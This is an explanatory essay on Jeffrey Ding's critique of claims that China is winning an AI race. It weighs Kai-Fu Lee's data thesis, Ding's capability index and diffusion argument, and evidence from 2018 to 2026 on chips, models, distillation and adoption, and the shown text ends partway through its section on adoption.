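# Jeffrey Ding's critique of the "AI superpower" and arms race narratives about China

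## What is the claim that China will win at AI, and who is Jeffrey Ding?

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who translates and analyses Chinese writing about artificial intelligence. Since 2018 he has argued that Western observers overrate China's strength in AI and that talk of an AI arms race is itself harmful. His best-known target is *AI Superpowers*, a 2018 book in which the investor Kai-Fu Lee predicted that China would soon match or overtake the United States in developing and deploying AI. This prediction, the AI superpower thesis, overlaps with the arms race narrative, which describes American and Chinese AI development as a contest that one side wins and the other loses. A person can hold either view without the other, and Lee made the prediction while warning against arms race talk.

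### How the alarm began

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game played in China since antiquity. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), Ding recounts that two professors who advised on China's later AI strategy called the match a "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a national space effort. Kai-Fu Lee, quoted by Pressbooks, used nearly the same words about AlphaGo's victory a year later over the Chinese champion Ke Jie.

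In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which English readers know mostly through DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017) lists the plan's goals. China's AI technology and applications should keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020. China should achieve a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025 and lead the world in theory, technology and application by 2030. The core AI industry's gross output should reach RMB 150 billion in 2020 and 400 billion in 2025, according to ChinAI Archive's *The Plan*, and RMB 1 trillion (about $150 billion) in 2030, according to Ding. By his estimate, the 2020 target alone meant a tenfold increase in three years. The phrase most widely quoted abroad was the plan's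 ambition for China to become the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. But Triolo and Goodrich's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) points out that China's technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company and head of a Pentagon advisory board, told a conference that China would have caught up by 2020, would be "better than us" by 2025 and would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. Reports soon presented this as Schmidt's own forecast, including Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017). The transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), shows that he was summarizing the Chinese plan. His summary was loose, since the plan's goal for 2025 was a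 breakthrough in basic theory, which is much less than being better than the United States. When someone in the audience asked for his own view, Schmidt said he assumed that the American lead would last about five more years. He thought the two countries might be level by then, but found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States in that time. Defense One reported that he also disliked the term "arms race", partly because AI is not in itself a weapon. He wanted more federal money for basic research and an immigration policy that let talented foreigners in.

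Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, heard the same talk and was reminded of Nikita Khrushchev's promise to bury the West. In Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now* (2017), he called for a response from the highest levels of government, including a free education for promising AI students who would then serve in a reserve corps. Later that month he told CNN (2017) he considered China's plan a "Sputnik moment" and wanted the White House to lead a national response. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had added to the concern in September by telling students that whichever country led in AI would rule.

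The phrase "AI arms race" spread quickly. A Google search for it returned fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by November 2018, according to *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a Foreign Affairs essay by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding. The race framing was still in use in July 2025, when the Trump administration titled its AI action plan "Winning the AI Race". *The Myth of the AI Race*, also in Foreign Affairs, describes a US government that treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor.

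### Kai-Fu Lee's thesis

Lee has worked in technology in both the United States and China. Born in Taiwan, he studied at Columbia and Carnegie Mellon, developed AI products at Apple, and led Microsoft Research Asia and then Google China. He left Google in 2009 and founded Sinovation Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests almost exclusively in China, with AI as its largest field. His career gave him firsthand knowledge of the Chinese technology sector and a financial stake in it.

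Lee's argument begins with deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, which he describes in *The Four Waves of A.I.* (2018), an essay adapted from the book. Engineers give a many-layered network a very large set of labelled examples from one domain, such as past bank loans and whether each was repaid. The network finds correlations, many too subtle for a person to put into words, and uses them to predict whether a new borrower will repay. Lee regards deep learning as the only true breakthrough in sixty years of AI research, and in 2018 he saw no sign of another. If he is right, most of the hard scientific work is done and what remains is to apply it, much as people once learned to use electricity for lighting, cooking and trains. Lee calls this the move from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. On this view, the shift helps China because its weakness in fundamental research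 matters less.

Lee also describes a move from an age of expertise to an age of data. The economist Preston McAfee, who otherwise disputes much of the book in *Review of AI Superpowers*, summarises the point as being that everyone has access to the same algorithms. Lee argues that once a company has enough computing power and competent engineers, the amount of data it has determines how accurate its systems are, and a few million more examples would help more than a few brilliant scientists.

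On this basis Lee credits China with four advantages: abundant data, hungry entrepreneurs, AI scientists and a friendly policy environment. Data is the most important of these in his argument. China had more than 800 million internet users in 2018 (Chandler, 2018, *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*), well over twice the population of the United States. These users also did more of their daily business by phone than Americans did, from hiring bicycles and ordering takeaway meals to paying taxes. At the Council on Foreign Relations event *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, Lee estimated that a Chinese company might have three to four times as many users as its American equivalent and three to four times as much information about each, which he rounded to a tenfold advantage. He therefore calls China the "Saudi Arabia of data", with data as the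 new oil.

In Lee's account, a brutal market shaped China's entrepreneurs. Chinese internet companies began by copying American ones, and because the law did little to protect ideas, anyone who succeeded faced many imitators. The survivors learned to build businesses that rivals could not easily copy. The restaurant-review site Dianping, for example, began running its own payment system and scooter couriers, while its American counterpart, Yelp, tried delivery and then went back to reviews. Owning the physical side of a business also gives a company more data.

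Lee claims that China has many AI scientists, but not that it has the best ones. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that the United States outnumbered China ten to one among perhaps a thousand "super experts". He said China had more of the next hundred thousand or so, and a lot more among a million people with some working knowledge of AI. That gave China the engineers "to build AI products, but not to disrupt AI".

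Finally, government policy helps mostly by signaling official support for AI. Lee knew of no central funding attached to the 2017 plan, but his portfolio companies sold more software after it appeared because banks that had read it became more willing to buy. Local governments then provided what private firms could not, such as a highway in Zhejiang province with sensors that communicate with cars.

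Lee concedes several advantages to the United States. He sorts AI applications into four waves: internet services, business analysis, perception (systems that see and hear) and autonomous machines. He gives American firms a decisive advantage in business applications, because they keep their data in more standard forms, and puts them well ahead in self-driving cars. He also thought China could not copy the way American universities draw talent from the whole world. Most important for his thesis, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that his premise of no second breakthrough on the scale of deep learning "may very well be wrong", and that if one came, the United States would probably lead again. His claim is therefore that China will overtake the United States if AI progress consists mainly of applying what researchers already know.

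Lee was also uneasy about where the comparison might lead. He did not think AI was a zero-sum contest, in which one side's gain is the other's equal loss, and he compared AI competition to the early export of steam engines and lightbulbs. He said the American and Chinese internet economies were parallel universes, so a Chinese company selling to Chinese customers took nothing from an American one. He expected the remaining countries to do much worse. Still, he sometimes used the language of racing. "We're in a global race to see who can implement faster and better", he told a conference in late 2018, according to Fortune's *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race to Implement AI* (2018). Readers mostly came away with the idea of a contest. The Economist declared in its headline on the book that China would prevail in the struggle for AI supremacy.

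### Jeffrey Ding's work

Ding went to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar and finished his doctorate there in 2021. As a student, he worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute, and started ChinAI, a weekly newsletter of translations from Chinese writing on AI that now has more than 17,000 subscribers. He later held research posts at Georgetown and Stanford before taking up his professorship at George Washington University. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* examines past industrial revolutions. As GovAI's *Book Talk* (2024) summarises it, he argues that diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy, matters more between great powers than who invents the technology. In his account, the most important technologies are general-purpose ones such as electricity, which have uses in most industries.

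He has made his case about China in many places over eight years:

- March 2018: *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute.
- November 2018: the Foreign Affairs essay with Remco Zwetsloot and Helen Toner, a review of Lee's book.
- June 7, 2019: testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, at a hearing on technology, trade and China's pursuit of AI. Ding lists this and his later testimony on his website.
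- February 24 and September 19, 2023: testimony to the same commission on how China trains its workforce, and to the Senate Intelligence Committee on AI and national security.
- 2024: the book, and interviews about it such as The Wire China's *Jeffrey Ding on the Spread of AI* (2024).
- 2025 and 2026: further interviews and issues of the newsletter.

Unlike most participants in the debate, Ding draws on Chinese-language sources. *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* (Ding, 2019) describes an asymmetry between the Chinese and English-language AI communities. When DeepMind or OpenAI announced a result, or an English-language group published a report on the misuse of AI, Chinese outlets published a translation and commentary within a day or two. In a version of the article quoted in The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence*, he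 wrote that most Chinese researchers could read the English original anyway. Few Western analysts read the Chinese technology press, although it was large, competitive and often sceptical of its own national champions. An American who relied on English coverage would have seen the headlines about Chinese spending but not this scepticism. For example, an article he picked out from the platform Huxiu argued that only two of China's four technology giants, Baidu and Huawei, were "really doing AI".

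Ding considered this one cause of Western exaggeration, along with sensational journalism and interest groups that benefit when China seems threatening. Machine translation has since made the texts easier to read, but someone still has to know which ones are worth reading. People who read the other side's language can still misunderstand the other side. In ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* Ding finds a Chinese essay's comparisons with Silicon Valley too crude. He also refers to an earlier issue on the "misperception spiral" between the two countries, in which Chinese thinkers misread American technology strategy as well.

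### Four myths

The 2018 report opens with a table of four common beliefs about China's AI effort, each with a correction. One belief was that the effort began with the State Council's plan. Ding replied that companies and local governments were already working on AI, and that the plan drew on older science and technology programmes. The city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan appeared, and a 2016 government programme had ranked AI sixth among 69 major tasks.

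Ding also disputed the belief that China's approach was top-down and monolithic. He thought the central government played an important guiding role, but he saw ministries, private companies, university laboratories and provinces each pursuing their own interests in the name of the national plan. Meeting a target that Beijing announces therefore depends on many organizations, which matters for anyone who reads Chinese targets as predictions.

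Many Westerners also assumed that nobody in China discussed the ethics or safety of AI. Ding pointed to a book from the research institute of Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, in which contributors called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. He described the discussion as still emerging, and other leading figures in Chinese AI dismissed such concerns.

The remaining myth was that "China is winning the AI arms race". Ding objected that China might define winning differently from the United States, and he thought China's main immediate motive was economic growth. But he also wrote that AI in warfare could provide a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. His AI Potential Index, which estimates each country's share of world AI capability, put China at about half the American level in 2018. China was behind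 in everything he measured except access to data.

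## Does China's data give it a decisive advantage?

If data is as important as Lee thought, China's shortage of advanced chips and leading researchers might not matter much. His dispute with Ding therefore depends heavily on how important data is.

Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding praised Lee's account of Chinese technology companies in their Foreign Affairs review of his book. They called it indisputable that China had far more data but disagreed with what he inferred from it.

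### The 2018 reply to Lee

Lee's argument holds only if deep learning is a single breakthrough that scientists have already made. Zwetsloot and colleagues replied that researchers laid its foundations decades ago and have improved it ever since through many small and medium-sized innovations, helped by faster hardware and larger data sets. If these innovations continue, American laboratories, which are strong in fundamental research, will make discoveries that a company focused on its next product will miss.

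OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in 2022, is evidence for their view. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023), Ding attributed its improvement over GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, more to a new training method than to greater size. OpenAI had people judge the model's answers and trained it on their judgments. Ding had just reviewed 26 large Chinese models and found no similar method in any of them. But he also estimated that Chinese laboratories had matched GPT-3 within one and a half to two years. The value of the head start that the United States gains from continuing innovation depends on how quickly others can copy its work.

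Zwetsloot and colleagues argued against comparing data to oil, because oil will run almost any engine while a data set is mostly useful for questions about whatever it records. Chinese companies would be hard to beat at predicting which news stories Chinese readers will click on, and probably at recognising faces in street surveillance footage, but neither skill helps much with other problems. Ding made the point again in McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, where he called data "always application-specific" and said that having the most mobile phone users does nothing for driverless cars. Engineers can also generate some of the data they need. Ding believed that Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, had recently driven more miles in simulation than on roads.

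Companies also can't always use the data they own. Tencent insiders described bureaucratic and technical obstacles that kept the company from combining the data its departments collected. When Lee describes an app that knows a user's meals, journeys and payments, he assumes that someone has combined those records. The think tank MacroPolo distinguishes between the breadth of data (how many users), its depth (how much about each), its quality and its diversity. It rates China as particularly strong in depth, which supports Lee, but finds that Chinese companies often trail American ones in quality and diversity. China's closed internet contributes to the lack of diversity. In his 2018 report, Ding noted that blocking Facebook and Google kept Chinese users' data for Chinese firms but could also exclude China from any wider pooling of data across borders.

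Lee wrote mainly about commercial products, and Zwetsloot and colleagues complained that he never explained why an advantage there should change the military balance. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology later studied this question. According to *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of their report, the Chinese government can requisition huge amounts of commercial data for its armed forces, but this data is often useless for military AI, such as a self-driving tank on cratered ground. Pottinger and Feith, two influential supporters of the opposite view, called data "the oil of the 21st century" in *The Most Powerful Data Broker in the World Is Winning the War* (2021) and thought Beijing was already beating the United States at gathering it. They meant health records, genetic sequences and supply-chain data as well as online habits. An intelligence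 service can exploit such records without building better AI, so their worry can be reasonable even if Lee's thesis is wrong.

Zwetsloot and colleagues also thought Lee overrated state-funded innovation. The $150 billion semiconductor fund that other analysts had cited as proof of China's edge had invested $12 billion since 2014, while South Korea's Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its semiconductor business in 2017 alone. Zwetsloot and colleagues added that big Chinese science projects had often diverted money from good laboratories to politically connected ones. Four years of slow spending is limited evidence about a long-term fund, and a lack of money no longer seems to be the main problem. By July 2025 MERICS, a German institute that studies China, listed ample funding among the strengths of Chinese AI and limited access to advanced chips among its vulnerabilities.

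### Privacy from whom?

Many Westerners expected China's data advantage to last because they assumed that its citizens, living under an authoritarian government, did not value privacy and that companies could therefore collect whatever they liked. In *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, Vanian (2019) reports Ding's reply that this overlooks a "crucial distinction" between privacy from the government and privacy from companies. Chinese consumers distrusted companies that were careless with personal data and worried about theft. Ding had translated surveys of thousands of Chinese adults in which a very large majority opposed the sharing of facial data.

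In 2023 Ding described Chinese concern about privacy as mostly practical, and he did not claim that Chinese attitudes were the same as American ones. He said people worried about hackers emptying their bank accounts more often than they valued privacy as a check on the state. Some Chinese academics do value it for that reason, including Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua University professor who has criticised facial recognition in the Beijing metro.

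Ding warned in 2018 that a new data protection law might end the supposed benefit of China's lax rules. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes how three laws passed between 2016 and 2021 put firm limits on how private companies collect, use and transfer data, while the state kept broad control over all of it. The supposed benefit of lax rules has largely ended for companies, though the same can't be said of the state's own surveillance.

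### How much would data have to matter?

Ding's AI Potential Index is a way to quantify the disagreement. He divided AI capability into four drivers and, for each driver, averaged measures of a country's share of the world total. The country's overall score is the simple average of its four driver scores.

| Driver | What Ding measured | China (%) | United States (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor market share (2015); funding for makers of FPGAs, a type of reprogrammable chip (2017) | 5.8 | 46.2 |
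| Data | Mobile users (2016) | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference (2015) | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies (2017); investment in them (2012–2016); funding for AI startups (2017) | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Average | | 17 | 33 |

Equal weights are only a starting point. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, regarded data as the "primary means of production" in AI and expected it to outweigh everything China lacked. Ding used the index to work out what that would require. Suppose data counts w times as much as each of the other drivers. China's other three scores add up to 48.5 and the American ones to 124.6, so the two countries are level when

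48.5 + 20w = 124.6 + 5.5w

This gives 14.5w = 76.1, so w is about 5.2. Ding instead multiplied the data score by a factor x, divided the other scores by x, and found that x had to be about 2.29. Data then counts x², or about 5.2, times as much as each other driver, though he reported this more loosely as "over four times". At that weight, data makes up nearly two-thirds of the index.

The result depends heavily on how one measures data. Ding wanted each country's share of the world's data, but he had estimates only for China, so he used the number of mobile users instead. That measure ignores how much data each person produces, which was half of Lee's argument. In a note, Ding acknowledged a report in which Lee's firm and the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote that Chinese consumers made fifty times as many mobile payments as Americans. If China's share of data is ten times the American share,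 as Lee estimated, its score becomes 55 and w falls to about 1.5. China would still trail, 26 to 33, at equal weights, but someone who thought data moderately more important than chips or researchers could reasonably have put China ahead.

That calculation has its own weakness because it treats all data as interchangeable. Ding later remarked that data from phone users does not help with driverless cars, and this objection applies to his own measure as well as Lee's.

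Other parts of the index are rough too. Its measures come from different years in a field that was changing fast. China's share of world funding for AI startups, for example, rose from 11.3% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. The two mobile percentages also imply different world totals, about 7.0 and 7.6 billion users, although using a single total only raises w to between 5.4 and 5.9. More basically, the index is an average, so plenty of one input can make up for a lack of another, but a laboratory with unlimited data and no chips cannot train anything. Ding called the index a first cut, said its relative sizes mattered more than the exact numbers, and noted that he could not quantify data quality or exceptional talent. The index is good evidence that China was well behind in several inputs in 2018, but only weak evidence that it had exactly half of America's capability.

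### What language models changed

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese leaders in 2017 mostly thought of AI as specific applications, such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition. Lee's data thesis suits such AI, where the company with the most records of a task has an advantage. By contrast, developers of large language models first train a model to predict text from an enormous and varied collection, then adapt it to many tasks with far less additional data.

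This counts partly against Ding as well. General text proved useful for many tasks, including translation, programming and answering questions, which makes it much more like oil than the data sets he had discussed in 2018. But China did not have an unusually large supply of it. Chinese makes up 5.2% of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and English 43.2%, according to Hot Air's *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms* (2025). The number of websites in China fell from 5.3 million in 2017 to 3.9 million in 2023. The payment records and scooter journeys that Lee had valued were little help in teaching a model to write.

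The shortage of Chinese text was less of a handicap than those percentages suggest. *The Sino-American tech race*, an Economist article, points out that models can apply what they learn in one language to another. GPT-4 did well in Chinese although its training data contained little of it, and Baidu trained its ERNIE model on a lot of English. Government policy was a separate problem. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023) described draft Chinese rules that would have required developers to verify the accuracy of their training data, which is nearly impossible with text from across the web. Ding expected the government to soften the draft but thought censorship would remain a burden.

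Compute, the processing power for training and running models, became a scarcer resource than data. In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, Ding and Xiao (2023) examined 26 Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022. Huawei stopped training its PanGu model after using about a fifth of the computation that OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Alibaba cut the planned training time for its PLUG model from 120 days to 35. The server maker Inspur, however, used slightly more computation than OpenAI had. The developers of only three of the 26 models reported using no chips from the American company Nvidia, and the United States has since restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China.

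The widest gap in Ding's 2018 index was also in hardware, where the American share was about eight times China's. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), Dan Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. The two figures measure different things, but both show an American advantage in hardware. Wang puts the American lead in models at only six to nine months, so compute has not proved decisive on its own either.

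Data may be regaining some of its importance in a different form. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that leading developers have largely exhausted the open web. The data that remains scarce is in companies' operating records, private databases and sensor readings from machines, and China is trying to bring it to market. Official exchanges handled or registered about 20% of Chinese data transactions in 2024, up from under 5% in 2021. As in the Tencent example, the obstacles are poor quality, incompatible formats and private firms' reluctance to take part. Lee also thought American companies had the advantage in business records. A Chinese lead looks more plausible in data from factories and robots, but so far it is only a policy goal.

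### Lee's later view, and the case for implementation

Some years after the book came out, The Wire China concluded that the world Lee foresaw had not come about, since most of the AI boom was taking place in the United States. Lee's more recent statements are narrower than his 2018 prediction. According to VentureBeat, he told a conference in October 2025 that China would come to dominate consumer AI and robot manufacturing, while the United States would stay well ahead in business AI and advanced research.

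By November 2026 Lee, who now runs his own AI company, put the best Chinese models six to twelve months behind American ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'Chinese companies are born to make money'*, quotes him saying that it was fair to doubt China's ability to make a breakthrough and that the United States was "way ahead on that", but that nobody should doubt China's ability to find a way to make money. He also denied that Chinese companies were mainly trying to win a race, and credited market competition, not government planning, for the models they release for anyone to download. But the state is still involved, as investors with government ties took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025.

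Implementation remains central to this argument but data no longer does, which seems right. Chinese companies came close to the leading models with much less compute and no great advantage in training text, by reproducing and adapting methods that mostly came from elsewhere. Lee said in 2018 that China had the engineers for this work. He was wrong to think that the age of discovery was over, but discoveries spread quickly enough for good engineers to stay close to the leaders.

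Implementation can also mean getting a whole economy to use a technology, and here Ding disagrees with Lee more sharply. Ding argues in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that China is weak at this, citing its limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills. He says mobile payments, one of Lee's favourite examples, succeeded because China had no established credit card system to displace and people needed little training to use them. Cloud computing and industrial software are harder to adopt because a firm has to build up experience with earlier systems and hire people who can run the new ones.

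## Has China been overtaking the United States in AI?

In June 2019 Ding told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the debate about China had an "AI abstraction problem". People use "AI" for so many different technologies that the statement "China leads in AI" has no definite meaning. He therefore compared the two countries in three ways: by the inputs and outputs of research, such as experts and patents; by layer of the industry, from chips and basic software to finished products; and by subfield, such as computer vision.

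| Ding's 2019 measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI patent applications also filed abroad | 4% | 32% |
| Citations of AI papers, against the world average | 15% below | 83% above |
| Share of top AI experts | 2% | 41% |
| Share of open-source AI software | 13% | 66% |

Inventors usually pay to protect an invention abroad if they expect it to be valuable, so the 4% suggests that many Chinese applications were worth little. It may also mean that many Chinese companies sold only at home. Ding found that China led in patents in the facial recognition subfield, so someone who looked mainly at surveillance cameras could reasonably have concluded that China was winning.

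Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, reached nearly the opposite conclusion later that year. In *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, published in The National Interest, he called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and military uses of AI and said it was on course to overtake the United States within a decade. Eric Schmidt, who had been more doubtful in 2017, co-authored a 2020 version.

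Much of Allison's evidence came from products already in use. WeChat Pay had 900 million users in China, while Apple Pay had 22 million in the United States. Chinese teams took the top five places in an international facial recognition contest. China also graduated 185,000 computer scientists a year, compared with 65,000 in the United States, and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence expected China to lead in the most-cited 1% of papers by 2025. Allison granted that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, business software and breakthrough research. But like Lee, he thought China would win a decade of implementation, and he added that it had plenty of cheap labour to clean its data.

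Some of Ding's 2019 figures have since reversed. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, reports that China leads in AI publications, with 41% of top papers. According to Luong (2026) in *Two Loops*, Alibaba's Qwen models now have over 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, more than any other model family. Allison was right about the direction of Chinese research, but his claim that "brainpower matters more than computing power" has held up much less well.

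### From invention to diffusion

Counts of papers, patents and experts mostly measure a country's ability to invent. Ding came to think this was the wrong thing to measure, and he criticised both optimists and pessimists about China for focusing on it. His essay on China's implementation gap criticises the Oxford scholars Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who expected China to fall short because it could not produce radical breakthroughs.

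His alternative starts from the economics of general-purpose technologies, which keep improving but deliver their benefits only when the industries that use them change too. Electricity did not transform productivity until manufacturers reorganised their factories and inventors developed appliances such as the washing machine. A country can make such changes with a technology invented elsewhere. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad.

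One of Ding's main historical cases is the United States between 1870 and 1914. He argues that America owed its rise to machine tools, which its firms adapted to almost every branch of manufacturing. This let them make interchangeable parts on a large scale, and the American economy grew faster than Britain's or Germany's. Most accounts of the period concentrate instead on new industries such as electricity and chemicals.

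Ding says a country has a "diffusion deficit" when it is much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them. He told the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2023 that observers had overrated Soviet science because they missed such a deficit, and that they were now making the same mistake about China. He limited the argument to economic growth and allowed that invention might matter more for prestige, control of supply chains and military power.

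Ding's evidence was mostly about older technologies. In 2018 over 85% of American firms used cloud computing, more than double the Chinese rate. This gap matters for AI because many firms get AI through cloud services. China ranked 83rd on a United Nations agency's index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States. By 2020 fewer than one in ten small and medium-sized Chinese companies had begun using data-based predictions to improve their operations. Chinese firms had also been slow to adopt industrial software, smart sensors and robots.

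Ding blames regulation for part of this. Internet censorship and rules on keeping data inside China made it hard for small firms to use foreign cloud services or even files on foreign servers. Large state-owned companies hesitated to hand their data to an outside provider. Skills were another obstacle. Only 29 Chinese universities employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 American ones. The comparison was partly a reply to Allison, who had counted graduates without considering the quality of the teaching.

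Ding also divided the 2020 indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a United Nations ranking of countries, into measures of invention and measures of diffusion. China's average world rank was 13.8 on invention and 47.2 on diffusion, while the United States averaged 11.9 and 26.9. The United States also ranked lower on diffusion, so the choice of indicators may explain part of China's drop, but China's drop was more than twice as large.

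Much of this evidence was already old in 2023. The information technology ranking came from a 2017 report. Robots no longer belong on the list, since Stanford's 2026 index ranks China first in them. Cloud computing has changed less, if Ding is right that China's adoption rate is still half of America's. He gave that figure in May 2026 but didn't say what date it was from.

### How close are the models?

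In December 2024, Ding called China "still very much a fast follower" in EIG's interview *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024). A month later DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released an app that rivalled ChatGPT on important tests at a fraction of the cost. The release shocked Silicon Valley and Wall Street (DW, *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?*, 2026). DeepSeek's model reasoned step by step before answering, as an OpenAI model had done four months earlier. DeepSeek was still following, but more quickly than Ding had expected in 2023, when he, Toner and Xiao wrote that China trailed "years, not months" behind in language models.

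The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI capability. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Ding and his co-authors therefore overestimated the gap. But Ding also told the Senate that the American lead should last, and every model at the index's frontier since 2023 has been American.

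Measures from 2026 disagree about the size of the lead. Stanford's index puts the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by about four months. Anyone can download open-weight models, and the best ones are now mostly Chinese. The difference in capability was similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When models improve quickly, a country only a few months behind can still lack important abilities.

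The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and said that it performed about as well as the best American models. Analysts quoted by Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, thought it could narrow the gap within weeks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire calls K3 probably the most capable Chinese model but cites a joint government assessment as evidence against Moonshot's claim. That assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), included a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top American models averaged 76.2%. Hacking is only one ability, but being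 first in it could matter a great deal, and Ding's argument about slow economic adoption is less reassuring there.

American companies also spend far more than Chinese ones. Stanford's index puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion. Ding told UBS in June 2026 that Chinese laboratories invest much less because they have restricted access to the best chips, less money, and, perhaps most importantly, fewer business customers willing to pay.

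China can train large models on its own chips, but its leading developers still mostly prefer foreign ones. Chinese developers interviewed for Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the international leaders. The most advanced Chinese models still depend largely on foreign chips accessed through partners abroad, even though Beijing has in effect shut out two of Nvidia's chips and DeepSeek announced a move to Huawei's in April 2026, according to the South China Morning Post. Ding, in *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, called it misinformation that DeepSeek had trained its latest model entirely on Chinese chips, but he credited the delivery company Meituan with training a model of over a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips.

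### Copying and sharing

Part of the dispute over the gap concerns distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models on an industrial scale. Many Chinese commentators considered this hypocritical, according to *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, an article from the newsletter ChinaTalk. Three US security agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies in September, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*

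It is less clear how much distillation helps. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an American official who says Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although Anthropic and OpenAI restrict it in their terms of service.

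Ding rejects the idea that Chinese laboratories depend on distillation. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (Ding, 2026) warns that broad language about "distillation attacks" could hurt American developers too. It also doubts that Anthropic is the right company to complain, since Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it had pirated books. Neither point establishes how much Chinese models rely on American ones. Heavy reliance would support Ding's older description of China as a follower, because distillation needs a stronger model to learn from. It can keep a laboratory close to the leader but is unlikely to put it ahead.

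Technology also moves from China to the United States. Perplexity, an American search company, lets subscribers use one of Moonshot's models, which Ding cites as evidence that no purely American or purely Chinese AI industry exists. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) reports that two committee chairmen named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of Chinese models. The chairmen consider this use a security risk. In Ding's framework, it also benefits the United States, because the productivity gains from a Chinese model go largely to the companies that use it.

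In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download. Chinese lab leaders told the Asia Society that the government was not pressing them to close their models, although Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions.

### Is China now ahead in adoption?

China's government has made diffusion an explicit goal. Its "AI Plus" plan, launched in August 2025, emphasises adoption over building human-level AI and aims for AI agents to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, according to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026). The targets are open to interpretation. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, notes that the plan covers uses ranging from AI-assisted medical diagnosis to philosophy research and "spiritual comfort".

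The plan's supporters point to how local governments turn national targets into projects. The city of Liuzhou, for instance, invested 200 million RMB in the robot maker UBTECH to bring its robots into local car supply chains, according to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute. The new Five-Year Plan also promotes cloud computing among businesses, as Kendra Schaefer explains in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*. Ding mentions businesses' limited use of cloud computing more often than any other weakness, so success there would directly undermine his argument.

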